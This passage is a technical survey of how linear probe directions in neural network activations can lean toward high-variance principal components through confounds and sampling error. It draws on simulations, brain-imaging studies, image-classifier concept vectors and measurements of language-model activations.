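If a nuisance has two equally common values, such as a text's language being English or French, a correlation of 0.2 with the label means that 60% of the positive examples and 40% of the negative ones are in English. Many datasets that nobody would call badly balanced are split like this.

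The contributions of several nuisances add as vectors. If 25 independent nuisances lie in perpendicular directions, each with a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.04 with the label, then each contributes a term of length 0.4. Together they account for 80% of the squared length, as much as the single nuisance with a correlation of 0.2. Each nuisance accounts for only about 3%, so looking only at the first principal component would miss the problem.

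If the label is independent of the activations, the sampling error in the average of yx over n examples has covariance matrix Var(y)Σ/n. If a balanced ±1 label shifts the activations, the shift is the same in every product yx because y² = 1, so it adds no error. The error covariance is then Σ_W/n, which differs from Σ/n only along the mean difference.

Along v, the typical sampling error is sd(g)/√n, the same as the error from a confound whose correlation with the label is 1/√n. A nuisance independent of the label will typically have a correlation with it of about 0.1 in a sample of 100 examples and about 0.01 in a sample of 10,000. A chance correlation in the sample affects a probe fitted to it in the same way as a real one.

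The expected squared length of the error, summed over all directions, is the total within-class variance, tr(Σ_W), divided by n. In the 100-dimensional example, the trace is 200 and the true covariance vector has length 1, so with 200 examples, half of the probe's expected squared length is sampling error.

### The example in numbers

To work out how well the probes in this example classify, we assume that g is Gaussian within each class and that a score above zero means a positive prediction.

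With no correlation and unlimited data, the probe is w. The score has a mean of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives an accuracy of 84%.

Now let the nuisance have a correlation of 0.2 with the label while its overall standard deviation stays at 10. Its mean becomes +2 in the positive class and −2 in the negative class, and its variance within each class falls from 100 to 96. The noise e adds 1, for a within-class variance of 97 along v. The calculation then goes as follows:

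1. The probe is w + 2v, with a squared length of 1 + 4 = 5. The share on v is 4/5, or 80%.
2. The mean score is 1 + 2 × 2 = 5 for the positive class and −5 for the negative class.
3. The within-class variance of the score is 1 + 4 × 97 = 389, so the standard deviation is 19.7.
4. The mean is 5/19.7 = 0.25 standard deviations from zero, which gives an accuracy of 60%.

LDA divides the mean difference in each direction by the within-class variance there. The result is w + (2/97)v, or about w + 0.02v, which is 1.2 degrees from w. Its accuracy is just under 85%, slightly better than w alone, because the nuisance carries a little information about the label.

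With too few examples and no correlation, the expected squared error is 101/n along v and 99/n over the other 99 directions combined. The typical error along v is therefore about 1 at n = 100 and 0.1 at n = 10,000. The share of the expected squared length on v is 1.01/(1 + 1.01 + 0.99) = 34% at n = 100 and 0.0101/(1 + 0.0101 + 0.0099) = 1% at n = 10,000.

| Probe | Direction | Share on v | Accuracy |
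|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, no correlation, unlimited data | w | 0% | 84% |
| Difference in means, correlation 0.2, unlimited data | w + 2v | 80% | 60% |
| LDA, correlation 0.2, unlimited data | w + 0.02v | 0.04% | 85% |
| Difference in means, no correlation, 100 examples | w ± v, plus errors elsewhere | 34% | about 54% |
| Difference in means, no correlation, 10,000 examples | w ± 0.1v, plus errors elsewhere | 1% | about 76% |

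The accuracies in the last two rows are for an error of typical size along v. The share at n = 100 varies a lot between samples. It would be below about 19% in half of them and above about 66% in one in twenty.

The last row shows that even a small eigenvector share can noticeably reduce accuracy. Only 1% of the probe's squared length is on v, so the probe points almost exactly in the right direction, but the within-class variance of the activations is about 100 times as large along v as along w. The nuisance therefore contributes half of the score's within-class variance and lowers accuracy by 8 percentage points.

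Accuracy also depends on whether the correlation persists. If the nuisance and the label are uncorrelated in new data, the accuracy of the probe w + 2v falls from 60% to 52%, close to chance. If the correlation reverses to −0.2, the probe's accuracy is 44%, below chance. The accuracy of the LDA direction stays between 83% and 84% in both cases.

LDA has an advantage in this example because we assumed that Σ_W is known. With 100 examples in two classes, the deviations from the class means span at most 98 of the 100 dimensions, so the estimated Σ_W has no inverse. The regularised formula of Sadeghi and Becker doesn't need this inverse. Up to an overall scale, it multiplies the mean difference along each eigenvector of Σ_W by λ/(eₖ + λ), where eₖ is the within-class variance along that eigenvector. They measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the example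 with a correlation of 0.2, τ is 1.96, and setting λ = τ with the true Σ_W gives w + 0.06v and an accuracy of 83%, so a fair amount of regularisation preserves most of the benefit of LDA. But when examples are scarce, making λ very small does not recover LDA. Sadeghi and Becker show that the probe direction instead approaches the part of the mean difference that lies outside the span of the within-class deviations.

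### When the difference in means is the discriminant direction

The nuisance was equally large in both examples, but the difference in means was the best classifier without the correlation and a poor one with it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives isotropic noise as the condition for the difference in means to agree with LDA. That condition is sufficient, but the example without the correlation shows that it is stronger than necessary.

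Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, prove a lemma with the exact condition. If Σ_W has an inverse, the difference in means Δ and the LDA direction Σ_W⁻¹Δ lie on the same line if and only if Δ is an eigenvector of Σ_W. The proof takes two lines:

1. If Σ_WΔ = aΔ for some number a, then Σ_W⁻¹Δ = Δ/a, which is parallel to Δ.
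2. If Δ = bΣ_W⁻¹Δ for some number b, then multiplying by Σ_W gives Σ_WΔ = bΔ, so Δ is an eigenvector.

In the uncorrelated example, Δ lies along w, which is an eigenvector of Σ_W. With a correlation of 0.2, Δ lies along w + 2v, which is not an eigenvector because the within-class variances along w and v differ (1 and 97, respectively).

Since Σ = Σ_W + p(1−p)ΔΔᵀ, Δ is an eigenvector of Σ exactly when it is an eigenvector of Σ_W. By the lemma, if a difference-in-means probe computed from unlimited data lies entirely on one principal component, it is also the LDA direction. Complete collapse onto the first component would therefore not reduce accuracy on data from the same distribution, provided that LDA is the best classifier there. A partial tilt, like the 80% share in the example, does reduce accuracy. But agreement with LDA does not show that the probe measures the intended property. If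 the nuisance had a correlation of 0.9 with the label, both probes would score about 98% or 99% while depending heavily on the nuisance.

The second part of the lemma covers the cases in between. The cosine of the angle between Δ and the LDA direction is at least 1/κ, where κ is the condition number of Σ_W, its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. For a unit vector u along Δ, the cosine is uᵀΣ_W⁻¹u divided by the length of Σ_W⁻¹u. The numerator is at least one over the largest eigenvalue, and the denominator is at most one over the smallest, so the ratio is at least 1/κ.

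The bound guarantees that the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart, but little more for realistic spectra. In the correlated example, the condition number κ is 97, so the cosine is at least 0.01, which allows an angle of up to 89.4 degrees. The actual cosine is 0.47, an angle of 62 degrees. In the uncorrelated example, κ is 101, so the bound is slightly weaker, yet the cosine is exactly 1. The angle depends on where the mean difference lies among the within-class variances, and κ measures only the spread of those variances.

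The bound is weak partly because the proof takes the worst case for the numerator and the denominator separately, although no single vector attains both unless κ is 1. Kantorovich's inequality, a standard result about positive definite matrices, gives the best possible bound in terms of κ, 2√κ/(1 + κ). For κ = 97 this is a cosine of 0.20, or an angle of 78 degrees, which is much better than 0.01 but still allows the two probes to be nearly perpendicular.

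For some activations κ is infinite. LayerNorm, a step in many transformers that subtracts the mean of an activation's coordinates and rescales the result, leaves one direction with no variance. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, prove that this holds for any distribution of inputs and that the direction can be computed from LayerNorm's scale parameters alone. Before training, the direction they predicted matched the measured one to four decimal places in all nine LayerNorm models they tested. They also found that training produced further directions with almost no variance. The lemma requires Σ_W to have an inverse, so it does not cover a probe that reads activations straight after LayerNorm. RMSNorm, an alternative that does not subtract the mean, creates no such direction.

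Pham and colleagues note that adding a multiple of the identity matrix to Σ_W lowers its condition number, and they conclude that the two directions become strongly correlated when the within-class scatter is not extremely anisotropic. At the regularisation strength Sadeghi and Becker write as λ = τ, the condition number is at most the number of dimensions plus one. For a 4,096-dimensional activation where one direction holds 10% of the within-class variance and another holds almost none, the condition number is about 411. The lemma then guarantees a cosine of at least 0.002, and Kantorovich's inequality guarantees at least 0.10.

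Measured cosines are higher than these guarantees but far from 1. For truthfulness and sentiment in three language models, Sadeghi and Becker found cosines of 0.25 to 0.46 (angles of about 76 to 63 degrees) between the difference in means and the regularised discriminant at λ = τ. The mean differences in real activations are therefore spread over directions with very different within-class variances. The angles do not show whether the high-variance part of each mean difference comes from the property or from a confound, because both would produce the same angle.

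## Simulations and brain-imaging data: how far estimates lean towards the first component

Anyone who simulates a dataset knows the true direction and can measure how far each method's estimate is from it. Statisticians have run such simulations for PLS, and neuroscientists have compared PLS with canonical correlation analysis on brain scans. Most of these studies relate two large sets of variables, such as brain connections and questionnaire answers, so their estimates lean more towards the first component than those of a probe with one label would.

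### The probabilistic model against plain PLS

*On some limitations of probabilistic models for dimension-reduction* contains two simulation studies. Both have 20 variables in x, 20 in y and three latent dimensions, with samples of 50, 250, 500, 1,000 and 5,000. Étiévant and Viallon generated 1,000 datasets for each setting and estimated the weights in three ways:

- by fitting the probabilistic model of el Bouhaddani and colleagues with its own maximum-likelihood algorithm;
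- by plain PLS-SVD, which only decomposes the sample covariance between x and y;
- by two separate PCAs, one of x and one of y, which ignore the link between them.

The score was the median absolute cosine between the estimated and true weights, which is 1 when they lie on the same line.

The first study simulated data from the probabilistic model. All three estimates were reasonably close to the truth, and their cosines with it approached 1 as the sample grew. PCA did about as well as the others, as the theorem implies. But Étiévant and Viallon put the estimated components in the true order before scoring them, so the study doesn't show that PCA can identify the component most strongly linked to y.

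In the second study, the noise had an arbitrary covariance matrix. Étiévant and Viallon also discarded any draw in which the top principal components were too close to the directions of largest covariance. PCA therefore missed the true weights by a wide margin, as intended, while PLS-SVD still did well. The probabilistic model did much worse than PLS-SVD and not much better than PCA, and its estimates were closer to PCA's than to PLS-SVD's.

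PLS-SVD and the probabilistic model had the same data and the same target, so the collapse came from the model's assumption of isotropic noise, not from maximising covariance. But we can't tell from this study how often the model would fail this way on real data, because Étiévant and Viallon selected cases in which PCA fails. The test was also easy for PLS-SVD, because the true weights were by definition the directions of largest covariance and even the smallest sample had more examples than x had variables.

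### Few samples: stable weights that are wrong

Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, simulated a harder case, in which the variance of the k-th principal component falls as a power of k. In one example it is proportional to 1/k, so the first component has 100 times the variance of the hundredth. They linked x and y through a single pair of randomly drawn directions with a chosen correlation. They required only that each direction explain at least half as much variance as an average component and that the resulting covariance matrix be valid.

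They then drew many samples and computed three quantities:

- the weight error, which is 1 minus the absolute cosine between estimated and true weights;
- the stability, which is the average absolute cosine between weights from independent samples;
- the similarity to the first principal component, which is also a cosine.

With 100 variables on each side, a true correlation of 0.3 and few samples, the stability of canonical correlation analysis was close to zero. PLS weights were fairly stable on average, though this varied a lot between simulated populations. Their error was very high, however, so different samples tended to give similar weights that pointed in the wrong direction. The PLS weights leaned strongly towards the first principal component, especially in small samples, while the canonical correlation weights did not.

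Helmer and colleagues measured each method's error against that method's own target, which for PLS is the true covariance direction. The PLS error is therefore a tilt caused by sampling, not a difference between the methods' targets.

Repeated fits can agree just because they all lean towards the first component. Two samples from one population have almost the same covariance matrix, and so almost the same first component, whatever the labels are. If two fits each have a cosine of 0.9 with that component and their remaining parts are unrelated, the cosine between them is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A researcher might take this for a successful replication even if none of the agreement comes from the label.

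Switching to canonical correlation analysis does not remove the need for a large sample. Helmer and colleagues found that it needs about 50 samples per variable, counting the variables on both sides, when the true correlation is 0.3. Studies of brain and behaviour typically have about five. Across 100 canonical correlation analyses that they collected from 31 publications, the number of samples per variable alone predicted the published correlations with an R² of 0.83.

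### The same pattern in brain scans

Helmer and colleagues repeated the comparison on two collections of brain scans. The Human Connectome Project provided functional scans of 948 people and diffusion scans, which trace the brain's wiring, of 1,020. UK Biobank provided functional scans of 20,000. The researchers reduced the brain data and the behavioural data to 100 principal components each. They then split people into pairs of non-overlapping groups and compared the weights within each pair.

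In the Human Connectome Project, the weights had low stability for canonical correlation and intermediate stability for PLS. In UK Biobank, stability was close to 1 for both. The PLS weights leaned markedly towards the first component in all the datasets, while the canonical correlation weights had almost no similarity to it. The association was significant in permutation tests even where the weights were unstable.

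Sampling error probably doesn't explain why the UK Biobank estimates lean towards the first component. The largest groups had 10,000 people, or 50 per variable, and the association was as strong in held-out people as in those used for fitting. The association between brain and behaviour may really lie along high-variance directions. It could also come from a nuisance factor that affects both, although the researchers had removed the linear effects of head motion, age, sex and several other confounds.

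*Static and dynamic fMRI-derived functional connectomes represent largely similar information* (Matkovič, Anticevic and colleagues, 2023) found a stronger lean towards the first component. The study related functional connectivity, the statistical association between activity in different brain regions, to 58 measures of cognition, emotion and personality in 1,003 people from the Human Connectome Project. It estimated connectivity in five ways and reduced the connectivity data and the 58 measures to 20 principal components each, which left about 25 people per variable.

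| | PLS | Canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of behavioural weights with the first behavioural component | about 0.80 | 0.10–0.25 |
| Correlation of behavioural loadings with that component | about 1.00 | 0.60–0.75 |
| Brain–behaviour correlation in the training data | 0.15–0.20 | 0.30–0.35 |
| Brain–behaviour correlation in held-out data | 0–0.05 | about 0.25 or 0.05, depending on how connectivity was estimated |

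The PLS loadings agreed across all five estimates of connectivity, with correlations above 0.91. Matkovič and colleagues suggest that this was because the loadings all resembled the first behavioural component. The held-out results support this. In new people, the PLS correlation was close to zero, while canonical correlation analysis reached 0.25 with the simpler estimates of connectivity, so PLS largely missed an association that was present in the data.

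The table also shows that loadings lean towards the first component more than weights do. A loading is the correlation between one variable and the score w·x. The covariances of all the variables with that score form the vector Σw, and multiplying by Σ magnifies the part of w that lies on high-variance components. Even canonical correlation loadings can therefore resemble the first component when the weights do not.

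### One label against many

The weights that leaned towards the first component in the Matkovič study were those on behaviour, which correspond to the labels. With only one label, there are no such weights to estimate, and there is also less sampling tilt in the weights on x.

To see why, suppose that x and y are unrelated. The sample covariance of x with the j-th variable of y is then a random vector cⱼ, whose own covariance matrix is proportional to Σ. PLS-SVD picks the unit vector u that maximises the sum of (u·cⱼ)² over all the variables of y, which is the top eigenvector of

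c₁c₁ᵀ + c₂c₂ᵀ + … + c_q c_qᵀ.

With many independent y variables of similar variance, this sum approaches a multiple of Σ and its top eigenvector approaches the first principal component, so pure noise produces an almost complete collapse. With a single label, the sum has one term and u points along c₁, whose expected squared length is divided among the components in proportion to their variances. If there are 100 components and the kth has variance proportional to 1/k, the first gets only 19%.

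Probes also show less false stability than PLS with many variables on both sides. In the same example, two probes fitted to independent samples with meaningless labels would typically have a cosine of about 0.2, compared with 0.1 for random directions in 100 dimensions. Agreement between independent samples is therefore better evidence against sampling tilt for a probe than for that kind of PLS, but it is not evidence against a confound that both samples share.

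Léger and Chatelain (2025), in *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*, prove related results for PLS-SVD when the number of samples and the number of variables on each side grow in proportion. A strong structure found only in x can produce a spurious PLS component that aligns with that structure and with nothing meaningful in y. Even when x and y share a signal perfectly, the estimated direction is generally skewed unless the signal is infinitely strong. PLS still detects shared directions better than separate PCAs do. Whenever the PCAs detect all of them, PLS does too, and its signal stands out more clearly from the noise. These results don't cover a single label, because they require the number of y variables to grow.

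For one label, a rough estimate of the required sample size follows from the sampling term in the previous section. Let p be the number of dimensions and r the correlation between the label and the score along the true covariance direction. Suppose that this direction has the average variance, tr(Σ)/p. Then:

1. The squared length of the true covariance vector is r² × Var(y) × tr(Σ)/p.
2. The expected squared length of the sampling error is about Var(y) × tr(Σ)/n.
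3. The two are equal when n = p/r².

At that sample size, the probe is typically about 45 degrees from the true direction. The size is about 1,100 examples with 100 dimensions and a correlation of 0.3, and about 5,000 with 4,096 dimensions and a correlation of 0.9. If the property's direction has ten times the average variance, a tenth as many examples are enough, so high variance along the right direction makes a covariance probe easier to estimate.

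### Patterns and filters

In the studies so far, the covariance direction was either the target or had no known truth to match. Research on image classifiers has compared it with a different target, the direction in which a concept shifts the activations. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) sets out the underlying idea by writing an activation as

x = αs + βd.

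The number α measures how strongly the concept is present. The pattern s is the direction in which the concept shifts the activation x, and the distractor d is a direction of variation unrelated to the concept. A filter is a vector w that recovers α from x. It needs w·d = 0, so that the distractor has no effect, and w·s = 1, so that w·x = α. Unless s and d are perpendicular, the filter must point in a different direction from the pattern.

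Neuroscientists face the same problem when they predict what a person is doing from brain activity. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a classifier may put weight on a brain source with no relevant signal because that source helps cancel noise elsewhere, so a map of the weights would highlight the wrong part of the brain. In 2014 Haufe and colleagues published a way to convert such weights, or filters, into patterns, which *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* writes as a = Σw.

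The same multiplication by Σ turns weights into loadings. Multiplying least-squares coefficients by Σ gives the covariance direction, as the previous section showed. A difference-in-means probe is therefore a pattern, while LDA and logistic regression give filters. Converting a poorly estimated filter into a pattern does not correct the estimate. If w is mostly sampling noise, Σw will lean towards the top principal components, as the loadings did.

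### Concept vectors in toy data

Researchers who study image classifiers call a probe direction a concept activation vector. Pahde and colleagues compared patterns and filters in a toy example with two activations. The concept adds 1 to the first activation. Both activations have independent noise of variance σ², and a distractor of variance 1 acts along a line at angle τ to the vertical.

The difference in means stays on the concept's axis whatever the angle, because the distractor is unrelated to the label. The classifier's weights turn away from it. Among filters that respond equally to the concept, Pahde and colleagues show that the one with the least noise is proportional to

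(1, −sin τ cos τ / (σ² + cos² τ)).

They prove that logistic regression and, with enough data, support vector machines (classifiers that maximise the margin between the classes) favour this direction over the concept's true direction. When σ² is 0.1 and the distractor lies at 45 degrees, the filter points 40 degrees below the concept's axis.

The first principal component in this example is 38 degrees above the axis. The difference in means points exactly along the concept direction, but its eigenvector share on the first component is 62% because the concept and the distractor are not perpendicular.

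### Concept vectors in trained networks

Pahde and colleagues also trained three image networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0) on data with planted concepts. They put timestamps on 1% of the melanoma images in a skin-cancer dataset and brightened 20% of the hand X-rays in one age group. A third dataset contained artificial birds in ten classes, each defined by one body part.

The researchers controlled the images, so they could make pairs with and without a concept and take the difference in activations as the true direction. The patterns were closer to this direction than the filters from support vector machines were, in every convolutional layer of VGG16 and on all three datasets. As expected, the filters were better at separating images with the concept from those without it. When examples are scarce, good separation is weak evidence that a probe has found the true direction. In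 *Probing the Probes* (2025), logistic regression separated the training examples perfectly for all 148 concepts tested.

However, this measure of truth favours patterns, because the true direction is a difference between activations with and without the concept, and a pattern is a difference between the corresponding means. With enough examples and no confounding, the two should be nearly the same.

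Pahde and colleagues also ran a more independent test, in which they used the vectors to repair the networks, which had learned the timestamp and the brightness as shortcuts. They fine-tuned each network with a penalty on its sensitivity along the concept vector, then measured accuracy on test images that all contained the planted artefact. The table gives the best of four filters in each case.

| Network | Artefact | No correction | Best filter | Pattern |
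|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| VGG16 | timestamp | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet18 | brightness | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| ResNet18 | timestamp | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | brightness | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The standard errors are about 0.01, so the pattern was clearly better in five of the six cases. In VGG16, the pattern also cut the share of the network's decision attributable to the timestamp region from 0.62 to 0.26, while the best filter cut it only to 0.54. However, the pattern sometimes reduced accuracy on clean images. For ResNet18 with timestamps, clean accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.76 with the pattern, while no filter lowered it below 0.82.

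The advantage mostly disappeared for real artefacts. With sticking plasters in the skin images, accuracy on the affected images in VGG16 was 0.79 for the pattern and 0.78 for the best filters. Every method had the same accuracy in ResNet18, and in EfficientNet-B0 accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.79 with the pattern. Pahde and colleagues note that the plasters had little effect on ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0 to begin with, and that their automatic method for pasting plasters into test images makes errors.

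None of these experiments measured how much of a pattern lay on the first principal component. They show that a covariance direction can be useful in a real network, but that direction might still lean towards high variance.

### Sample size, independence and the choice of target

Pahde and colleagues' toy example has only two dimensions and a strong concept. With 100 examples and the values above, sampling error typically rotates the difference in means by about 9 degrees. In Helmer and colleagues' simulations, the link is weak and the noise has up to 100 dimensions on each side. These differences can make the same estimator look reliable in one study and unreliable in the other.

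The toy result also depends on the distractor being independent of the label. When the two are correlated, neither method recovers the concept's axis, and which one comes closer depends on the strength of the correlation. At a correlation of 0.3, the difference in means is off by 17 degrees towards the distractor, even with unlimited data, while the filter is off by 35 degrees in the opposite direction. At 0.7, the errors are 26 degrees for the difference in means and 19 degrees for the filter.

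Pahde and colleagues suggest that correlated signals may explain the one planted case in which their pattern lost, the brightness artefact in ResNet18. They leave separating correlated concepts to future work. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) takes up that problem, starting from the same pattern vectors.

Even with unlimited data and no confound, which direction is better depends on what it is used for. Repairing a shortcut requires the pattern, which is the direction in which the artefact moves the activations. Pahde and colleagues say a filter may be better for deciding whether a concept is present in an image.

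## Measurements of activations: where the variance lies and where probe directions fall

In the middle layers of some language models, a single direction accounts for almost all the variance of the activations. Most labelled directions that researchers have measured account for only a few per cent of the variance, but a few must lie mostly along the first principal component.

### How unequal the variance is

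Li and Subramani (*Model Internal Sleuthing*, 2025) studied how language models represent a word's identity and its grammatical form, such as plural or past tense. They recorded activations for the nouns, verbs and adjectives in a set of English sentences, and counted how many principal components account for a given share of the total variance. The table shows these counts for the middle layer of seven models, with the accuracy of a linear probe for grammatical form at the same depth.

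| Model | Dimensions | Components for 50% | Components for 90% | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1 | 1 | 97% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 1 | 1 | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1,536 | 1 | 1 | 96% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 8 | 794 | 96% |
| BERT-Base | 768 | 100 | 451 | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 240 | 2,051 | 97% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4,096 | 310 | 2,279 | 96% |

In seven of the 16 models with published counts, one principal component accounts for at least 90% of the middle-layer variance. This concentration mostly disappears towards the first and last layers. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, it takes 391 components to account for half the variance in the first layer and 96 in the last.

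The probes worked about equally well in both kinds of model, so the dominant component can't hold most of the information. In Pythia's middle layer, a linear probe also identified the word itself, out of several thousand possibilities, with 87% accuracy. A single score on the dominant component could not distinguish that many words, so the probe must have used the other directions, which together hold 10% of the variance or less.

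These probes used ridge regression. In a layer like Pythia's, a difference-in-means probe trained on labels assigned by coin flip would have about 90% of its expected squared length along the first principal component, regardless of the number of examples.

### Massive activations

The layers with one dominant component also contain individual coordinates with very large values. Li and Subramani found values of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama 3 8B were 30 to 40. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, describes these "massive activations" as a few coordinates with values far above the median. The same coordinates are large for every input, but only on a few tokens, most often the first token or a delimiter.

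A single coordinate of this kind can account for nearly all the variance. Suppose its value is 8,000 on 1% of sampled tokens and close to zero on the rest. Its variance is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 8,000², or about 634,000. If each of the other 1,535 coordinates has a standard deviation of 5, their variances add up to about 38,000, so the one coordinate holds 94% of the total.

The result depends on which tokens the researcher samples. If none of them has the massive activation, the same coordinate adds almost nothing to the variance. This may explain part of the difference between the models in the table. The Llama and Gemma tokenisers put a start marker before the first word by default. The GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 tokenisers do not, so the first word of a sentence is the first token those three models receive.

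For the same reason, a probe that reads only the last token of each text will often avoid the problem, but one that averages over all tokens may not. Averaging divides the first token's value of 8,000 by the number of tokens, which gives 800 for a text of ten tokens and 727 for a text of eleven. If the positive examples have ten tokens and the negative ones have eleven, the class means differ by 73 along this coordinate. If the labelled property shifts the activations by 10 in some other direction, this one-token difference produces a confound tilt, with 98% of the probe's squared length on the outlier coordinate.

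Researchers knew about outlier coordinates before the current models. In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling a few of them disrupted BERT, and Timkey and van Schijndel showed that these coordinates distort measures of similarity between activations. In 2022, Puccetti and colleagues linked the coordinates' size to word frequency. In 2024, Sun and colleagues described massive activations in large language models and showed that setting just a few of the largest to zero ruins a model's output.

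### Attempts to remove them

Some researchers think massive activations are a side effect of the transformer's design, and others think the network needs them. Vemula tested one version of the first view, that they arise because the same vector has to serve as both working memory and final answer. He trained small models, with 160 million and 290 million parameters, that had a separate vector for each role. Layers could overwrite the scratch vector but could only add to the protected vector, from which the model produced its output.

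The outlier reappeared in the protected vector. Vemula measured the outlier's size as the ratio of the largest coordinate's average magnitude to the median coordinate's. At 290 million parameters, this ratio was 28.3 in a standard model and 7.0 in the protected vector, where the outlier was also more concentrated on the first token. A stronger penalty on writing to the protected vector concentrated the outlier further on that token. Vemula concludes that massive activations probably serve a function.

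For a covariance probe, though, the size of the outlier matters more than its purpose. QK-normalisation, which rescales the vectors that attention compares, lowered the ratio to 6.8 in an otherwise standard model, and all the 290-million-parameter models predicted text about equally well. So a change of architecture can shrink the outliers with little effect on text prediction, even if it can't eliminate them. Nobody has shown that this holds for much larger models. The ratio also compares average magnitudes, so it is only indirect evidence about variance.

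In *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, Tuomi (2026) replaced the massive-activation coordinates in one layer of Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) with constants equal to their averages over a body of text. This removes their variance but keeps their mean. The next-token loss rose by only 0.086 on a sample of 16 sentences. Together with the severe damage from zeroing, this suggests that much of what the network uses is the average value, which does not affect covariance.

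Tuomi mainly studied the mean activation. Removing its direction at the same layer raised the loss by 0.493, so the mean matters for the network's predictions. It cancels out of a difference-in-means probe as long as both classes share it. Tuomi found that the mean directions for two samples of prose had a cosine of 0.97 to 0.98, but those for prose and code had a cosine of only 0.76 to 0.84. If a dataset mixes prose and code, part of the mean therefore becomes variance, and a probe for a label correlated with the mixture will pick it up.

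### The variance along truth directions

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes to separate true from false statements in nine datasets. They used logistic regression with a penalty on the weights rather than the difference in means. For layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they report the share of the total variance along each probe and the largest share along any direction perpendicular to it.

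Poulis and colleagues used these numbers to describe a plot, but the numbers also limit how much of each probe can lie on the first principal component:

1. The variance along a probe is the average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the probe's eigenvector shares. It is therefore at least the first eigenvalue times the share on the first component.
2. The first eigenvalue is at least as large as the variance along any direction. So the share on the first component is at most the variance along the probe divided by the largest perpendicular variance.
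3. If the variance along the probe exceeds that of every perpendicular direction, the first component must be less than 45 degrees from the probe, because in the plane that contains both, the top eigenvector lies closer to the axis with more variance. The share is then more than half.

| Statements | Variance along the probe | Largest perpendicular variance | Probe's share on the first component |
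|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, one operation | 1.0% | 32.6% | under 4% |
| Arithmetic, two operations | 0.7% | 36.0% | under 2% |
| Arithmetic, three operations | 0.5% | 28.2% | under 2% |
| City is in a country | 17.0% | 29.3% | under 59% |
| City is not in a country | 13.6% | 8.5% | over 50% |
| Two city facts joined by "and" | 29.3% | 18.5% | over 50% |
| Counting among two cities | 3.3% | 11.6% | under 29% |
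| Counting among five cities | 1.1% | 42.6% | under 3% |
| Counting among six cities | 1.1% | 34.8% | under 4% |
| Mean | 7.5% | 26.9% | |

In five of the nine datasets, almost none of the truth probe's squared length lies along the first component, even though that component accounts for at least 28% of the variance. In two others, more than half of the probe's squared length lies along it.

Those two probes may still be working as intended, because the gap between the classes contributes to the variance along them. The better a probe separates the classes, the larger the gap's share of the variance. Suppose the scores in each class are Gaussian with equal variance, and a random true statement scores higher than a random false one 99% of the time. The class means are then about 3.3 standard deviations apart, and the gap accounts for 73% of the variance along the probe. Separation was close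 to perfect for both datasets, so most of the variance along these probes probably comes from the label.

For counting among five cities, the same probability was 0.82. The variance along that probe is 1.1% of the total. By the same calculation, the gap accounts for about 30% of the variance along the probe, or 0.3% of the total, and the rest is variance within the classes.

A probe can separate well even when it carries a small share of the variance. Separation was also nearly perfect for counting among two cities, where the probe carries 3.3% of the variance.

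### The variance along a score direction

Zhao (2025), in *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces*, used ridge regression to fit a direction to numerical scores instead of two classes. The dataset has 636 short sentences, each scored from −5 for despair and self-blame to 5 for compassion and connection. The direction accounted for 1.6% to 3.6% of the variance in four models that turn a sentence into a single vector, and 4.8% in layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the study's only ordinary language-model activations.

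Random directions averaged between 0.05% and 0.26% of the total variance, depending on the model. The expected share is one divided by the number of dimensions, which for Qwen2.5-3B is 1/2,048, or 0.049%. In that model, the score direction therefore has about 100 times the variance of an average direction. But when a few directions hold much of the variance, nearly all random directions have little weight on them, so almost any direction with some weight on a top component will have more variance than the random ones.

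The covariance direction for the same data would carry at least as much variance as Zhao's, because ridge regression divides the covariance vector's weight on each principal component by that component's eigenvalue plus a constant. This shifts weight towards low-variance components. Logistic regression doesn't follow this exact rule, but it also tends to give less weight to directions with a large spread within the classes. The difference-in-means probes for the nine truth datasets would therefore probably carry more variance than the logistic ones, and the limits in the table do not apply to them.

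### A contrast vector close to a first component

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compared a difference in means with a first principal component. They asked three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) to answer the same 240 questions while playing each of 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. For each model, they averaged the activations for each role, then subtracted the mean of these role vectors from the model's average activation when it responded normally. They called the result the "Assistant Axis".

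The contrast vector's cosine with the first principal component was above 0.71 in the middle layer of each model and above 0.60 in every layer. The square of this cosine is the fraction of the vector's squared length that lies along the component, so that fraction was at least half in the middle layers and at least 36% elsewhere.

But Lu and colleagues computed the components from 377 to 463 role vectors, not from individual activations. Each role vector is an average over many answers to the same questions, which removes most of the variation in topic and wording. The first component is therefore the direction along which the roles differ most. On 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components of this "persona space" explained only 19% to 34% of the activation variance. The first component computed from the chat activations themselves could point in a completely different direction.

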